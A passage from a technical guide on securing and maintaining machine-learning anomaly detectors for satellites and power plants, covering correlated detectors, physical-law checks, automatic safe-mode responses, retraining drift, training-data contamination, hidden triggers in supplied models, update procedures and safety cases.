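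The same limit applies on a satellite. SPARTA recommends authentication between the units on board as well as on the radio link. In the simulation by Vanlyssel and colleagues, this could have stopped another unit from impersonating the star tracker, if that unit did not have the star tracker's key. It would not have helped if the star tracker itself had been malicious.

Where secure communication is missing, CISA suggests checking whether a device sends messages too often. That check alone would probably have missed the false star-tracker data, which arrived at the expected rate.

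### Detectors that measure different things

A second detector helps most when it responds to something the first one ignores. In an invented example, the bearing of a satellite's reaction wheel should be at 30 °C when the wheel turns at 2,000 rpm. A level-based detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3 °C from that value, and a rate-based detector raises one when two consecutive readings differ by more than 1 °C.

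| Four successive readings, °C | Largest distance from 30 °C | Largest step | Level-based | Rate-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0, 30.2, 29.9, 30.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | no alarm | no alarm |
| 38.0, 38.2, 37.9, 38.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 | alarm | no alarm |
| 30.0, 32.0, 28.5, 31.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | no alarm | alarm |

The second row is the first row plus 8 °C. A constant offset c disappears when the rate-based detector subtracts neighbouring readings:

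(xₜ + c) − (xₜ₋₁ + c) = xₜ − xₜ₋₁.

A sudden jump of 8 °C would trigger one alarm at the start, but an offset that grows by 0.1 °C per reading would trigger none. Blakely's change-point detector had this weakness on the sodium loop. The third row shows the opposite case, in which a reading fluctuates too quickly but stays inside its normal range.

Neither detector helps if someone replaces the readings of a hot bearing with steady values near 30 °C. Operators can detect the substitution only by measuring another quantity or using another instrument.

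#### Why two models may fail together

Two neural networks trained on the same archive and channels are often not independent checks, because they share errors. If the archive contains months of hot-bearing readings, both can learn to treat 36 °C as normal. Tariq and colleagues' results also suggest that models share errors, since alterations prepared on a substitute model still had about half their full effect on the real one.

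Suppose each of two detectors misses a share m of faults, and ρ measures how strongly their misses coincide, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. Then

both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two detectors each miss 20% of faults and altered recordings, together they miss 4% when their misses are independent, but 16.8% when the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.8. At that correlation, the second detector adds very little. A non-exhaustive search found no measurements of ρ on satellite or power-plant data. An operator can estimate it during the acceptance test by counting the faults and altered recordings that both detectors miss.

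Two different detectors raise different false alarms, so if either one can alert an engineer, each should be set to produce about half the acceptable number. An attacker then has to deceive both to hide a fault but only one to cause a false alarm. If both must agree, the attacker can hide a fault by deceiving one but has to deceive both to cause a false alarm. An operator can therefore let either detector alert an engineer, and require both to agree before any equipment moves.

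The Aerospace Corporation recommends a related technique for certain critical spacecraft functions, chiefly encryption. The spacecraft runs several implementations of the same function and compares their outputs. The comparison can reveal an error that someone has caused in one implementation, but if all of them receive the same false temperature, their outputs will be wrong and still match.

#### Physical laws and extra instruments

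A check based on a physical law needs no training data, so nobody can corrupt it through the archive. Consider a water tank in a power plant with a cross-section of 10 m². Water flows in at 0.10 m³ per second and out at 0.08. With A for the cross-section, h for the water level and Q for the flows, the mismatch is

r = A × Δh/Δt − (Q_in − Q_out).

It should be close to zero. Here the level should rise by 2 mm per second, or 60 cm in five minutes. If the reported level stays flat, at least one of the three readings is wrong or the tank is leaking.

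The tolerance has to allow for instrument error. A 1% error in the inflow would shift the calculated level by 36 cm in an hour, so engineers should compare readings over short periods to keep the error from building up. The check is stronger when the three readings arrive by separate routes.

SPARTA lists similar checks for satellites. One compares the change in position reported by satellite navigation with the change the orbit allows. Another looks for navigation time that runs backwards relative to an independently kept clock. CISA calls this general type of check specification-based detection, because engineers define valid behaviour in advance instead of learning it from past data. The agencies think a learned baseline also works well in operational technology, as long as the training period covers every operating mode.

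If two instruments measuring the same quantity disagree, a third can show which is probably wrong. If three thermometers read 38.1, 37.9 and 31.0 °C, the middle value is 37.9 °C, and a single false reading can never push the middle value outside the range of the other two. The instruments should differ in make or operating principle, because three identical sensors may share a defect. The software should report the outlying reading instead of silently discarding it, since it may be the correct one, as it was on Hitomi.

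#### Security data as a second source

Security monitoring provides evidence that is missing from equipment readings. ESA and its contractors have built a platform that looks for signs of attacks in a mission's telemetry, commands, planning files and control-system logs. Roberts, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Security Monitoring for Space*, explain that planning files exist well before the spacecraft executes the commands in them. A model that reads only these files might therefore flag a manipulated plan before it takes effect.

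Adding sources can delay detection, because a detector that needs every source must wait for the slowest one. For the satellite's recorded telemetry, that means waiting until after the next ground contact. Not every source is useful, either. Roberts and colleagues left out the file-transfer logs because their simulated attacks did not affect those logs. They also could not collect the control-system logs from the same period as the other data, so their prototype analyses the control-system logs separately. A team that wants to compare sources should start recording them together early in the mission.

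### Hardening the model

Developers can also train a model on altered examples. In ordinary training they adjust the model's parameters θ to reduce the average error L on recorded readings x. Here they reduce the error on the worst altered version of each recording:

minimise over θ: average of max L(x + δ; θ), with every change in δ no larger than ε.

The limit ε is the largest change allowed to a reading. The developers find a damaging change within that limit, adjust the model to handle it, and repeat the process.

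Training an anomaly detector on altered examples mainly helps prevent false alarms. The detector learns from normal data, so the altered examples are altered normal readings, and it learns to give them low anomaly scores. The KOMPSAT-5 detector lacked this protection. To learn about hidden faults in the same way, a detector would need altered examples of faults, and few operators have enough faults on record.

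A larger ε protects against larger manipulations, but it can also hide real faults. If training teaches the wheel's detector to accept any shift of up to 3 °C, the detector is likely to miss a real fault that warms the bearing by 3 °C. The developers should therefore set ε well below the shift caused by the smallest fault that matters, and count missed faults again after training.

#### The water-treatment study

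In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) made 112,480 altered samples from the attack recordings of SWaT, the Singapore water-treatment plant that also supplied Kravchik and Shabtai's data. They trained three classifiers on these samples and 410,400 normal readings, then tested the classifiers on the original attack recordings, which contain 53,900 attack readings and 396,019 normal ones. The abstract gives an accuracy of 95%, which looks like a large gain.

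| Classifier | Accuracy | Attack readings flagged | Normal readings wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, best result | 95% | 34,060 (63%) | 0 |
| Decision tree, best result | 95% | 31,973 (59%) | 65 |
| Decision tree, worst result | 88% | 46 (0.1%) | 84 |
| Random forest | 88% | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is misleading here because 88% of the test readings are normal. A program that labels every reading "normal" would score 88%, and the random forest did exactly that. The paper's recall of up to 100% is the share of normal readings classified correctly, not the share of attacks detected. Gradient boosting missed 37% of the attack readings.

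The detector's lack of false alarms would still be impressive on independent data, but Mustafa and colleagues tested it on the same attack recordings that they had altered to make training samples. They did not train on the originals, but altered copies can carry much of the same information, so the detection rate for a new attack could be much lower than 63%.

The study also doesn't show that the training made a detector harder to deceive, because the results don't compare detection on altered readings before and after training. The classifiers learned from labelled attacks, so they are not strictly anomaly detectors. The experiment supports the modest claim that altered attack data can serve as training examples when a team does not want to use the originals. Its relevance to a satellite or a power plant is unknown.

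#### New kinds of alteration

This training covers only the kinds of alteration in its examples, which is a known weakness. A model trained to handle tiny changes across 1,500 inputs may still fail when one reading changes a lot or when someone replays old data. Mustafa and colleagues used a single attack method and list others as future work, but an attacker can choose a method after the developers have finished.

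Developers can measure this weakness by leaving one kind of alteration out of the training data and then testing the detector on it. If the detector handles drift and noise only when it was trained on both, the operator should not expect it to handle an alteration nobody has thought of.

When a simple model can guarantee a limit on how far an attacker can move the score, that guarantee is more useful than training. In the earlier example, changes of 0.1 standard deviations could move the wheel detector's score by at most 1 °C. With a threshold of 3 °C, such changes cannot hide a bearing that is more than 4 °C too warm, whatever method the attacker uses. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, so the operator still needs protected data and independent instruments.

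### Automatic responses on a spacecraft

The main argument for letting an on-board detector act is that ground operators can't respond until the next contact, and this applies to attacks as well as faults. Roberts and colleagues warn that a spacecraft may be lost if the response to an attack is too slow.

SPARTA's *Disable Fault Management* (2022), in its current version, recommends linking on-board intrusion detection to fault management so that their responses are coordinated. For example, security software might isolate a wheel controller because of suspicious messages just as fault protection is switching to the wheel it runs. Each response could be sensible alone, but together they could leave the satellite unable to point. The catalogue therefore treats a security response that conflicts with fault management as unsafe and rules out executing it automatically.

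A separate SPARTA requirement has the spacecraft enter a "cyber-safe mode" when it detects conditions that threaten it. In this mode, the spacecraft shuts down all nonessential systems and runs verified software from memory that ordinary commands cannot change. According to SPARTA, a predictable fallback stops malicious activity from spreading and makes recovery easier.

A deceived detector could force the satellite into safe mode. Fault management can override almost everything else on board, which makes it attractive to an attacker. Ordinary safe mode may also relax some security checks to make recovery easier, so a false alarm could leave the satellite more exposed. Safe mode interrupts the mission even when nothing is wrong.

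Both views, which appear in the same catalogue, are compatible because designers can connect the two systems and still check each response for misuse. SPARTA's advice on intrusion detection has also become more cautious. An earlier version described trapping and tracking the attacker as the ideal. Under the current version, the spacecraft, the ground or both may respond, and a mission may use machine learning only after validating its performance and how it fails.

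Existing practice tends to rely on people to respond to alerts. The ESA platform runs on the ground and sends its alerts to a dashboard and to other security systems, where analysts investigate them. Dimachkie opposes automatic remediation in operational technology because the affected process might be supplying a base with clean water. His objection is stronger for a plant than for a satellite, since plant staff can usually respond within minutes.

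#### When an automatic response is worth its cost

A rough calculation shows why the answer depends on the attacker. Let P be the probability that an alarm is real, H the loss that an immediate response avoids, and C the cost of entering safe mode. Acting at once pays if

P × H > C.

Suppose a satellite has five years (1,825 days) of useful life left, and waiting for the next contact after a real alarm carries a 10% chance of losing it. The expected loss from waiting, H, is then about 182 days. If entering safe mode loses two days of observations, C is two days, and an automatic response is worthwhile if at least 1.1% of alarms are real. If each entry into safe mode also carries a 1% chance of losing the satellite, C rises to about 20 days, and P, the share of alarms that are real, must exceed 11%.

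On these figures, even a detector with many false alarms could justify an automatic response to ordinary faults. For those faults, P depends on the equipment and the detector, but an attacker who can cause false alarms can lower P at will and might send the satellite back into safe mode after every recovery. Improving the detector's average precision does not solve this, so the design has to limit how often the detector can act.

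A mission that lets a learned detector trigger an action should therefore meet all of these conditions:

1. Serious harm could occur before ground staff can respond. If it could not, the alarm should wait for them.
2. The action is safe when the alarm is false, and the team has tested it with the settings now on board.
3. A second source agrees. It should use a different sensor and data route, and be a fixed limit or a physical check rather than another learned model.
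4. Fault protection keeps priority. The detector can request an action but cannot block or delay one, or change a limit.
5. Authentication and encryption stay on in the resulting state.
6. The detector can trigger the action only once before ground staff review it. Fault protection remains free to act as often as it needs to.
7. The satellite stores the readings that led to the action, and ground staff can disconnect the detector.

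Requiring agreement means the satellite will not act on a fault that only the learned detector finds. The team can reduce this drawback by allowing a milder action in that case, such as slowing the wheel within its normal range or storing more detailed readings for the next contact.

Few power-plant detectors would meet the first condition. Operators are on site, and the protection system already handles the events that are too fast for them. A learned detector that can stop a feedwater pump would save perhaps a few minutes but add a new way to cause a shutdown, so its alarm should normally go to an operator.

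## Retraining and updating the model safely

An operator tests and approves one version of a detector, but the equipment keeps changing. A satellite's bearings and solar panels age, and a new orbit or operating mode changes how much sunlight each part receives. Goetze and colleagues note that ESA's benchmark telemetry contains gradual component degradation and shifts between operating modes and mission phases. In a power plant, cooling water warms in summer, fuel varies, staff replace worn parts, and the plant runs at different power levels. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published with its Australian counterpart in December 2025, lists the drift of process models over time as an example of a significant risk.

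Some changes don't require retraining if the model receives their cause as an input. Given the cooling-water temperature, a model can predict a warmer pump in August, and given the operating mode, it can predict a different current in each mode. Ageing and repairs are harder to supply as inputs, so the model eventually needs retraining on newer data.

### The retraining dilemma

Without retraining, harmless changes cause more and more false alarms, but retraining may teach the model to treat a developing fault or falsified data as normal.

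Suppose a reaction wheel's bearing is wearing out, so its temperature at 2,000 rpm rises by 0.1 °C a week from the normal 30 °C. The detector raises an alarm when the temperature is more than 3 °C above the expected value. The team leaves one copy of the model unchanged and retrains another every four weeks on the last four weeks of data.

| Weeks of wear | Temperature | Score, original model | Score, retrained model |
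|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.4 °C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 30.8 °C | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 33.2 °C | 3.2 (alarm) | 0.6 |
| 52 | 35.2 °C | 5.2 (alarm) | 0.6 |
| 200 | 50.0 °C | 20.0 (alarm) | 0.6 |

The retrained model never raises an alarm. It expects the average of the previous four weeks, and just before the next retraining that average is six weeks out of date. With r for the weekly rise and T for the number of weeks between retrainings,

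largest score = r × 1.5T = 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 °C.

Wear could push the score above 3 °C only if it raised the bearing's temperature by more than 0.5 °C a week. Slower wear goes undetected until the bearing reaches its fixed limit of 50 °C, after almost four years.

Training on a longer period helps the model detect wear but prolongs the false alarms that follow a harmless change. If the team retrains on the whole archive, including two years of data from before the wear began, the alarm comes after about 34 weeks, only four weeks later than with the original model. But if the normal temperature rises permanently by 4 °C for a harmless reason, the same retrained model will raise false alarms for about eight months.

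Excluding readings that raised an alarm doesn't solve the problem either, because the slow wear in this example never raises one. Falsified data can also avoid raising an alarm. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes an attacker who changes the data gradually, so that each retraining makes the next change look normal. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) also identifies retraining during operation as an opportunity for attackers.

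Satellite anomaly detectors could realistically be retrained every month. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested this on ESA's benchmark in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, training each model only on the previous month's data. The detector found 41% of events on Mission 1, with a precision of 0.852, and 62% on Mission 2, with a precision of 0.721. On Mission 2 it also flagged about 20% of normal readings. They did not run the same detector without retraining or report slow faults separately, so the results do not show how many faults it learned to treat as normal.

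Alcarria and colleagues limit each change in the threshold to 5%. This prevents a sudden jump, but 12 increases in a row could still raise the threshold by 80%.

#### The dilemma measured on ship motors

In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, Tveten and Stakkeland (2024) measured both sides of the dilemma on 45 electric motors that drive ships. Maintenance had changed the cooling on some of them, and on one motor the temperatures settled about 7 °C below the model's predictions. The researchers added simulated overheating faults to the recordings. They also reversed the real temperature changes to test what would happen if the motors had become warmer instead.

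Two adaptive versions of the model added a correction to its temperature error without retraining the whole model. One applied the correction after detecting a lasting change, and the other applied it continuously.

| Change in normal temperature | Detector | False alarms | Faults missed | Typical warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer | Not adapted | 189 | 6.4% | 49 minutes |
| Warmer | Adapted | 4 or 10 | 10.5% | 42 minutes |
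| Warmer | Fixed limit, 130 °C | 1 | 0% | 15 minutes |
| Cooler | Not adapted | 4 | 6.9% | 48 minutes |
| Cooler | Adapted | 4 or 9 | 3.0% | 56 minutes |
| Cooler | Fixed limit, 130 °C | 0 | 0% | 15 minutes |

After the motors became warmer, adaptation removed almost all the false alarms but increased the share of missed faults. After the motors became cooler, it reduced the missed faults by more than half. A model that predicts too high a temperature is slow to detect overheating, so a model can be out of date even if false alarms have not increased. The fixed limit missed no faults but gave much less warning, which is a good reason to use it together with the model.

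Both adaptive versions ignore the most recent readings when they calculate the correction, to avoid learning a fault as normal. Tveten and Stakkeland recommend a delay longer than any plausible overheating event. This works when faults develop within hours and real changes in normal behaviour last for days. A bearing that wears out over a year would need a delay of about a year, and the correction would then come too late to be useful.

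### Deciding whether a change is harmless

A change in the readings alone is not enough reason to update the model. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026), a design for managing AI on board satellites, distinguishes between a change in the incoming data, doubtful model behaviour and confirmed loss of performance. Only labelled data or outside evidence can confirm a loss of performance. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, recommends checking the model when a change is detected, before deciding whether to update it.

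CPO Magazine reports a rule of thumb from US-led government guidance on AI data security that harmless drift is slow and manipulation is sudden. *BALLAST* (2026), a study of a simulated industrial system, similarly treats only abrupt changes as possible contamination and slow pump wear as a maintenance matter, but it did not test this alarm on degrading equipment. Operators should investigate sudden changes, but a slow change may be wear or gradual falsification, so they should not treat slowness as evidence that the data are safe to learn from.

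According to *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021), a single automatic drift detector cannot distinguish several kinds of drift, and changes are much less clear in data from real machines than in artificial data.

The team needs an inspection, a maintenance record or a separate instrument to establish whether a change is harmless. For example, if a bearing's temperature changed the same afternoon that staff fitted a new type of fan, the fan is a plausible explanation and easy to check. But if the temperature has been rising for three months and nobody knows why, the team should examine the bearing before retraining the model.

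*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending the detector's decisions during a confirmed change of operating conditions, until the detector has learned the new conditions. This is reasonable for an advisory detector if the display shows "no result" and staff resume the manual checks. Automatic suspension is risky because an attacker could switch off monitoring by imitating a change of conditions.

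### What contaminated training data does

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how contaminated training data affects detection, using only the SWaT water-treatment recordings. After preparation, the main data set had 449,919 readings of 44 measurements each, and 12% of them came from attacks.

The team trained 11 detectors on normal readings and then repeated the training with three kinds of contamination:

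- randomly selected attack readings that the training data presented as normal;
- attack readings that resembled normal operation most closely;
- normal readings with a little random noise added.

Contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training set. The team ran every combination three times, which gave 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. The data for setting thresholds and for testing stayed uncontaminated.

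The last column below gives each detector's lowest average F1 across the 12 combinations, calculated from the reported losses.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training | Lowest F1, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstructs 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded its surroundings are | 0.876 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based | Compares angles to nearby readings | 0.874 | 0.200 |
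| Autoencoder | Reconstructs one reading | 0.867 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures the distance to the fifth-closest reading | 0.848 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | Draws a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.746 |
| PCA | Measures the distance from the main directions | 0.813 | 0.768 |
| Histogram | Checks each measurement separately | 0.771 | 0.764 |
| Cluster-based | Measures the distance to groups of readings | 0.754 | 0.572 |
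| Isolation forest | Checks how easily a reading separates | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Robust covariance | Measures the distance from a trimmed average | 0.726 | 0.600 |

Four of the five detectors that scored best without contamination lost about half their F1 or more at the lowest level of contamination. With 1% random attack readings, the LSTM autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.881 to about 0.440, and the angle-based method's fell from 0.874 to about 0.305. In a year's archive, 1% is less than four days, so one unnoticed fault could account for that much. At their worst, the three methods that rely on nearby readings scored no better than a program that flags everything, which would have an F1 of about 0.217.

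These three methods are probably so sensitive because a handful of training examples can change their output. The nearest-neighbour detector treats a reading as normal if it is close to five training readings, so five similar attack readings in the training data are enough to make that attack look normal. PCA, by contrast, summarises the whole training set, and 1% of the data has little influence on the summary.

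Noise had almost no effect, but the team tried only one small noise level. The result therefore provides little evidence about the effects of a constant sensor error or coordinated changes to several measurements.

#### What limits the contamination results

For ten of the detectors, the team split the readings at random into training and test sets, so a contaminating attack reading could come from moments before or after a test reading in the same attack. This makes the contamination look more damaging than it might be for a new kind of attack. The LSTM autoencoder had its own test period, but its contaminating readings came from the other detectors' training set, so some may have come from that test period.

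The study is too optimistic in other ways. Ozbek and colleagues set the thresholds with clean, labelled data that included attacks, which few operators have. In practice, the same unnoticed fault could affect both the training data and the threshold. The team also did not optimise the contamination to mislead any detector. They cite earlier work in which deliberate contamination distorted PCA, so its good result here is not guaranteed to hold against such contamination. They also did not tune all the detectors equally.

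The study used no data from power plants or satellites, so its figures and ranking cannot be applied to them. SWaT's attacks were staged events, whereas a health detector also has to find slow wear. Two precautions can still reasonably be applied. A high score after clean training does not show that a detector tolerates contamination, and a detector that relies on a few nearby examples needs particularly clean data. Operators can test a detector's tolerance by adding recorded faults to a copy of their own training data.

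Even a detector that tolerates 10% contamination would fail in the bearing example, because after a few months every reading in the four-week training set comes from the worn bearing. PCA would learn the higher temperature as easily as any other model.

### Models received from suppliers

A model from a supplier may have learned from data with unnoticed faults, or someone may have trained it to give a wrong output when its input contains a particular pattern, called a hidden trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves almost exactly like a sound one, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal that the trigger exists.

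ESA and the Polish company KP Labs ran the Trojan Horse Hunt, a competition to find such triggers, from May to August 2025. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The organisers gave participants 45 forecasting models for three channels of real satellite telemetry. In 44 of them, a 12.5-hour pattern would make the model repeat that pattern in its forecast. The other had no trigger and served as a control. ESA's operations centre is considering using models of this type.

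Participants had to reconstruct each trigger pattern from the contaminated model, without access to its training data. They also received clean telemetry and an uncontaminated version of the model, and they knew the trigger's length and what kind of response to expect. The score was the average error as a share of the trigger's range, from 0 for a perfect reconstruction to 1 for the worst possible result.

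| Entry | Error | Time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| "No trigger" for every model | 0.173 | – |
| Organisers' method | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Second place | 0.051 | about 1 hour |
| First place | 0.044 | about 13 hours |

Only half of the 217 teams did better than answering "no trigger" every time. The best reconstructions looked very similar to the real triggers, and the second-placed method took less than 90 seconds per model. Finding simple triggers before accepting a model therefore seems feasible.

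The error of 0.044 does not measure how often a method would detect a trigger. An acceptance check first has to decide whether a trigger exists, and the competition included only one model without one. The top three teams handled that model correctly, although the second-placed team entered "no trigger" by hand after its search had repeatedly failed. One trigger-free model is far too few to estimate how often the check would reject a sound model. Kotowski and colleagues also warn that the leading methods do not scale well to triggers of unknown length, delayed responses or more complicated effects.

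The competition tested forecasts rather than anomaly scores. If a detector compares readings with a forecast, a false forecast could cause an alarm, or hide a fault if it happened to match the faulty readings. In the organisers' worst case, a spacecraft repeatedly enters safe mode, but this would require a system that acts on the forecasts.

A buyer's contract should require the supplier to provide the model file, because the methods that search for triggers run the model many thousands of times and some need its internal values. The supplier should also provide an earlier trusted version, a description of the training data and notice of every change. The buyer can then search for triggers and ask spacecraft or plant engineers to examine any pattern the search finds, because an unusual response may come from a legitimate manoeuvre in the training data. A search that finds nothing is weak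 evidence of safety, so the buyer should still set the model's permitted uses on the assumption that it can be wrong.

A buyer with enough data can train a model from scratch instead of adapting the supplied one. This removes a trigger stored in the supplied model, but not one hidden in training data from the same supplier.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

A common way to update a model safely is to keep the current version running while testing a candidate against it. Lim, Lee and Bang (2026), in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, tried this on recordings from an experimental loop that reproduces the main parts of a pressurised-water reactor. Their model forecast temperatures, pressures and flows rather than detecting anomalies.

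The system replaced its current model with a candidate model only if the candidate reduced the average error without increasing the number of large errors or producing more physically implausible values. It tested candidates on both old and recent data, kept the last stable model for rollback and recorded every decision. In the best-performing version, language-model agents recommended changes, but the system used fixed rules to accept or reject them. This version's average error was 5.72, 19% lower than the 7.06 of an unchanged model. The test covered only two operating sequences, and the differences between the adaptive versions were uncertain.

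These rules suit a forecasting model but are not enough for an anomaly detector, because a model that has learned a fault as normal predicts the faulty readings better. In the bearing example, each retrained model has a smaller error on recent data than the original, so a comparison based on that error would approve every harmful update. *Power Plant Performance Modeling with Concept Drift* (2017) suggests replacing a model only if the new one performs better on the next few samples. That test has the same weakness when the purpose is to find faults.

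The operator has to compare the candidate model with the original baseline as well as with the current model. For example, the team might allow the expected temperature at 2,000 rpm to change by up to 0.5 °C at each update, but require an inspection before it moves more than 1 °C from the original 30 °C.

| Update | Expected temperature | Change from previous model | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
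| Week 4 | 30.2 °C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Week 8 | 30.6 °C | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Week 12 | 31.0 °C | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Week 16 | 31.4 °C | 0.4 | 1.4 (stop) |

Comparing each update with the previous model never stops an update, but comparing it with the original model stops the fourth one, about 14 weeks before the original model would have raised an alarm. The earlier stop is possible because a four-week average is less noisy than a single reading, so the team can set a tighter limit for it. Engineers should still derive the limit from their own equipment's normal variation.

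### An update procedure

The following procedure applies to a model that the operator retrains and, as far as the contract allows, to one that a supplier updates.

1. Write down why the model needs an update and what evidence shows that the equipment is healthy. "Too many alarms" is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the alarms are false.

2. Record where the training data came from. The record should name the sensors, dates, software versions and conversions, and the people who selected or removed data. Willkie (2025), a law firm, summarises the recommendations of *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint government guidance, as including digital signatures and tracking of data origin. Leave out periods with known faults, unresolved alarms or suspected manipulation.

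3. Keep a protected reference set that nobody uses for training. It should contain readings from times when an inspection had confirmed that the equipment was healthy, in every season and operating mode the detector has to cover. It also needs recorded faults and altered copies of normal data. The people who train the model should not be able to change it. After a genuine change to the equipment, add new healthy recordings and keep the old ones with a note of when they applied.

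4. Run the current model, the candidate and the original on the reference set. Compare their expected values and the faults they find, using the same false-alarm budget. Then repeat the acceptance test for the candidate, including its new threshold.

5. Run the candidate beside the current model without any authority. Its output must not change a test date or trigger an action. Engineers should examine every alarm that only one of the two models raises, particularly those that disappear with the candidate. The trial should include the conditions that made the update necessary, so a model retrained for start-ups has to go through some start-ups.

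6. Ask someone who did not train the model to approve it, together with the engineer responsible for the equipment. They should approve the model, threshold, data conversions and alarm-grouping rule as one package, because changing any of these can change the alarms.

7. Keep the previous package ready and practise returning to it. A satellite team that runs the detector on board should store the old version there too, if memory permits, so that a short command can restore it. If the old model also learned from suspect data, go back to the last version from before those data, or switch the detector off and use limit alarms and manual checks.

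8. Record the versions, data, test results, approvals and any rollback. When someone later discovers that a sensor was wrong in March, the record should show which models learned from it.

A small plant may find this too much work every month. It can update less often, or correct one value for a known change instead of retraining everything, as Tveten and Stakkeland did. Even small corrections need a limit on their total size and a comparison with the original.

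The team should stop an update if any of these signs appears:

- Nobody can explain the change in the readings, or an inspection has not confirmed that the equipment is healthy.
- The origin of some training data is unknown, a signature doesn't match, or two copies of the archive differ.
- The candidate misses a recorded fault that the current or original model finds.
- Expected values move in the same direction at several updates in a row, or exceed the limit on total change.
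- The number of alarms falls sharply without a repair or another known cause.
- Related measurements in the new data no longer agree physically, such as a lower bearing temperature with a higher motor current at the same speed and cooling.
- The candidate responds strongly to a short input pattern that has little effect on a trusted model.
- The supplier cannot explain what it changed.

After stopping the update, the team can keep the current model in service only if it is still fit for its permitted use. If it isn't, the team should treat the detector as unavailable until they find the cause.

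## Making the safety case to a regulator or mission owner

An operator who has tested a detector and controlled its updates still has to persuade someone who took no part in the work. Safety-critical industries usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author starts with one claim, divides it into smaller claims that a reviewer can check, and attaches evidence to each. The author should include evidence against the claim, because a reviewer who finds that it was left out will doubt the rest of the case.

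British nuclear operators have to show in their safety cases that they have reduced risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK regulator, worked through what this means for AI with several companies and other regulators. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes trial cases for two uses, reading X-ray images of welds and sorting nuclear waste. Each rests on three claims:

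- the team has defined the system's requirements well enough;
- the system meets them at the start;
- the system will go on meeting them.

Neither use is equipment monitoring, and ONR does not treat the report as a formal regulatory position. But the three claims suit a monitor well, particularly the last one, since drift can invalidate the other two. A US plant makes a similar argument in the safety analysis report it submits to the NRC.

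### A short case for an advisory pump monitor

In this invented example, a safety-related cooling-water pump runs for most of the year, and staff test it every three months. A learned detector reads the pump's vibration, bearing temperature, flow and motor current from the plant database and shows alarms to the pump engineer.

The main claim is that adding the monitor does not make the pump less likely to work when needed. This holds only under the conditions in the pump's statement of permitted use, which match those in the earlier standby pump example. The most important condition is that the quarterly test continues.

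This is a modest claim because it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will find faults. As long as the quarterly test continues, a fault that the monitor misses stays hidden no longer than it would without the monitor. The safety case therefore depends more on the other safeguards than on the model.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has defined what the monitor must do | Statement of permitted use, STPA | The fault list covers bearings but not seals | Damage that nobody thought to list |
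| The other safeguards work without the monitor | The limit alarm runs on a separate computer | The limit alarm uses the same vibration sensor | A loose sensor could silence both until the next test |
| The monitor finds some bearing faults early | It flagged 9 of 12 recorded faults | It missed all three faults that arose at low flow | Twelve faults are a small sample |
| False alarms do not make the pump less available | Two in a one-year trial | Staff stopped the pump for eight hours each time | The long-run rate may be higher |
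| The monitor never shows a healthy pump without good data | It displayed "no result" when engineers removed data or stopped the clock | After one restart it took 20 minutes to do so | Combinations of failures that nobody tried |
| Staff keep up their other checks | The log shows every round during the trial | Rounds became shorter towards the end | Habits may change once the trial is over |
| Updates will not undermine these claims | Update records and a protected reference set | The team has not yet carried out a real update | Slow wear that looks like drift |

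The fourth row is the most likely to defeat the main claim. Suppose the pump develops one bearing fault every ten years, and the fault stays hidden for 1.5 months, or about 1,095 hours, until the next test. The monitor found 75% of the recorded faults, but with only 12 of them the team can be 95% confident only that the detection rate is above 47%. Using this lower figure,

hours saved per year = 0.1 × 0.47 × 1,095 ≈ 51.

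False alarms could cancel almost the whole benefit of the monitor. A plant that sees two in one year loses 16 hours to them, and at that rate the monitor seems to be a clear gain. But the plant's long-run average could be as high as about 6.3 a year, at the same level of confidence, and these would take up 50 hours.

The plant can avoid stopping the pump for most false alarms if a technician first checks the bearing with a hand-held meter while the pump is running. This doesn't require improving the model, but the safety case should then include the check among its conditions.

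#### Counter-evidence from elsewhere

Research on similar equipment can also count against a claim. At the NRC, Villarreal and colleagues used a training simulator to build a monitor for the recirculation pumps of a boiling-water reactor. An autoencoder learned normal behaviour from about four hours of full-power operation, and a second network identified the type of fault. Both networks performed well on the six originally planned faults, which were runaway pumps and failed seals.

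The team then tested both networks on a leak in a heat-exchanger tube, and both did worse because their seven input measurements did not capture the effects of such a leak well enough. The autoencoder was trained without examples of faults, but the team had chosen its inputs partly by watching how the simulated plant responded to pump malfunctions. A detector trained only on normal data can therefore still depend on which faults its designers had in mind.

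A reviewer could reasonably ask the same about the pump in the example, because vibration, temperature, flow and current may not reveal a cracked casing. The team can answer by testing the monitor on a recorded fault that they did not consider when choosing its inputs, or by listing cracked casings among the faults it does not cover.

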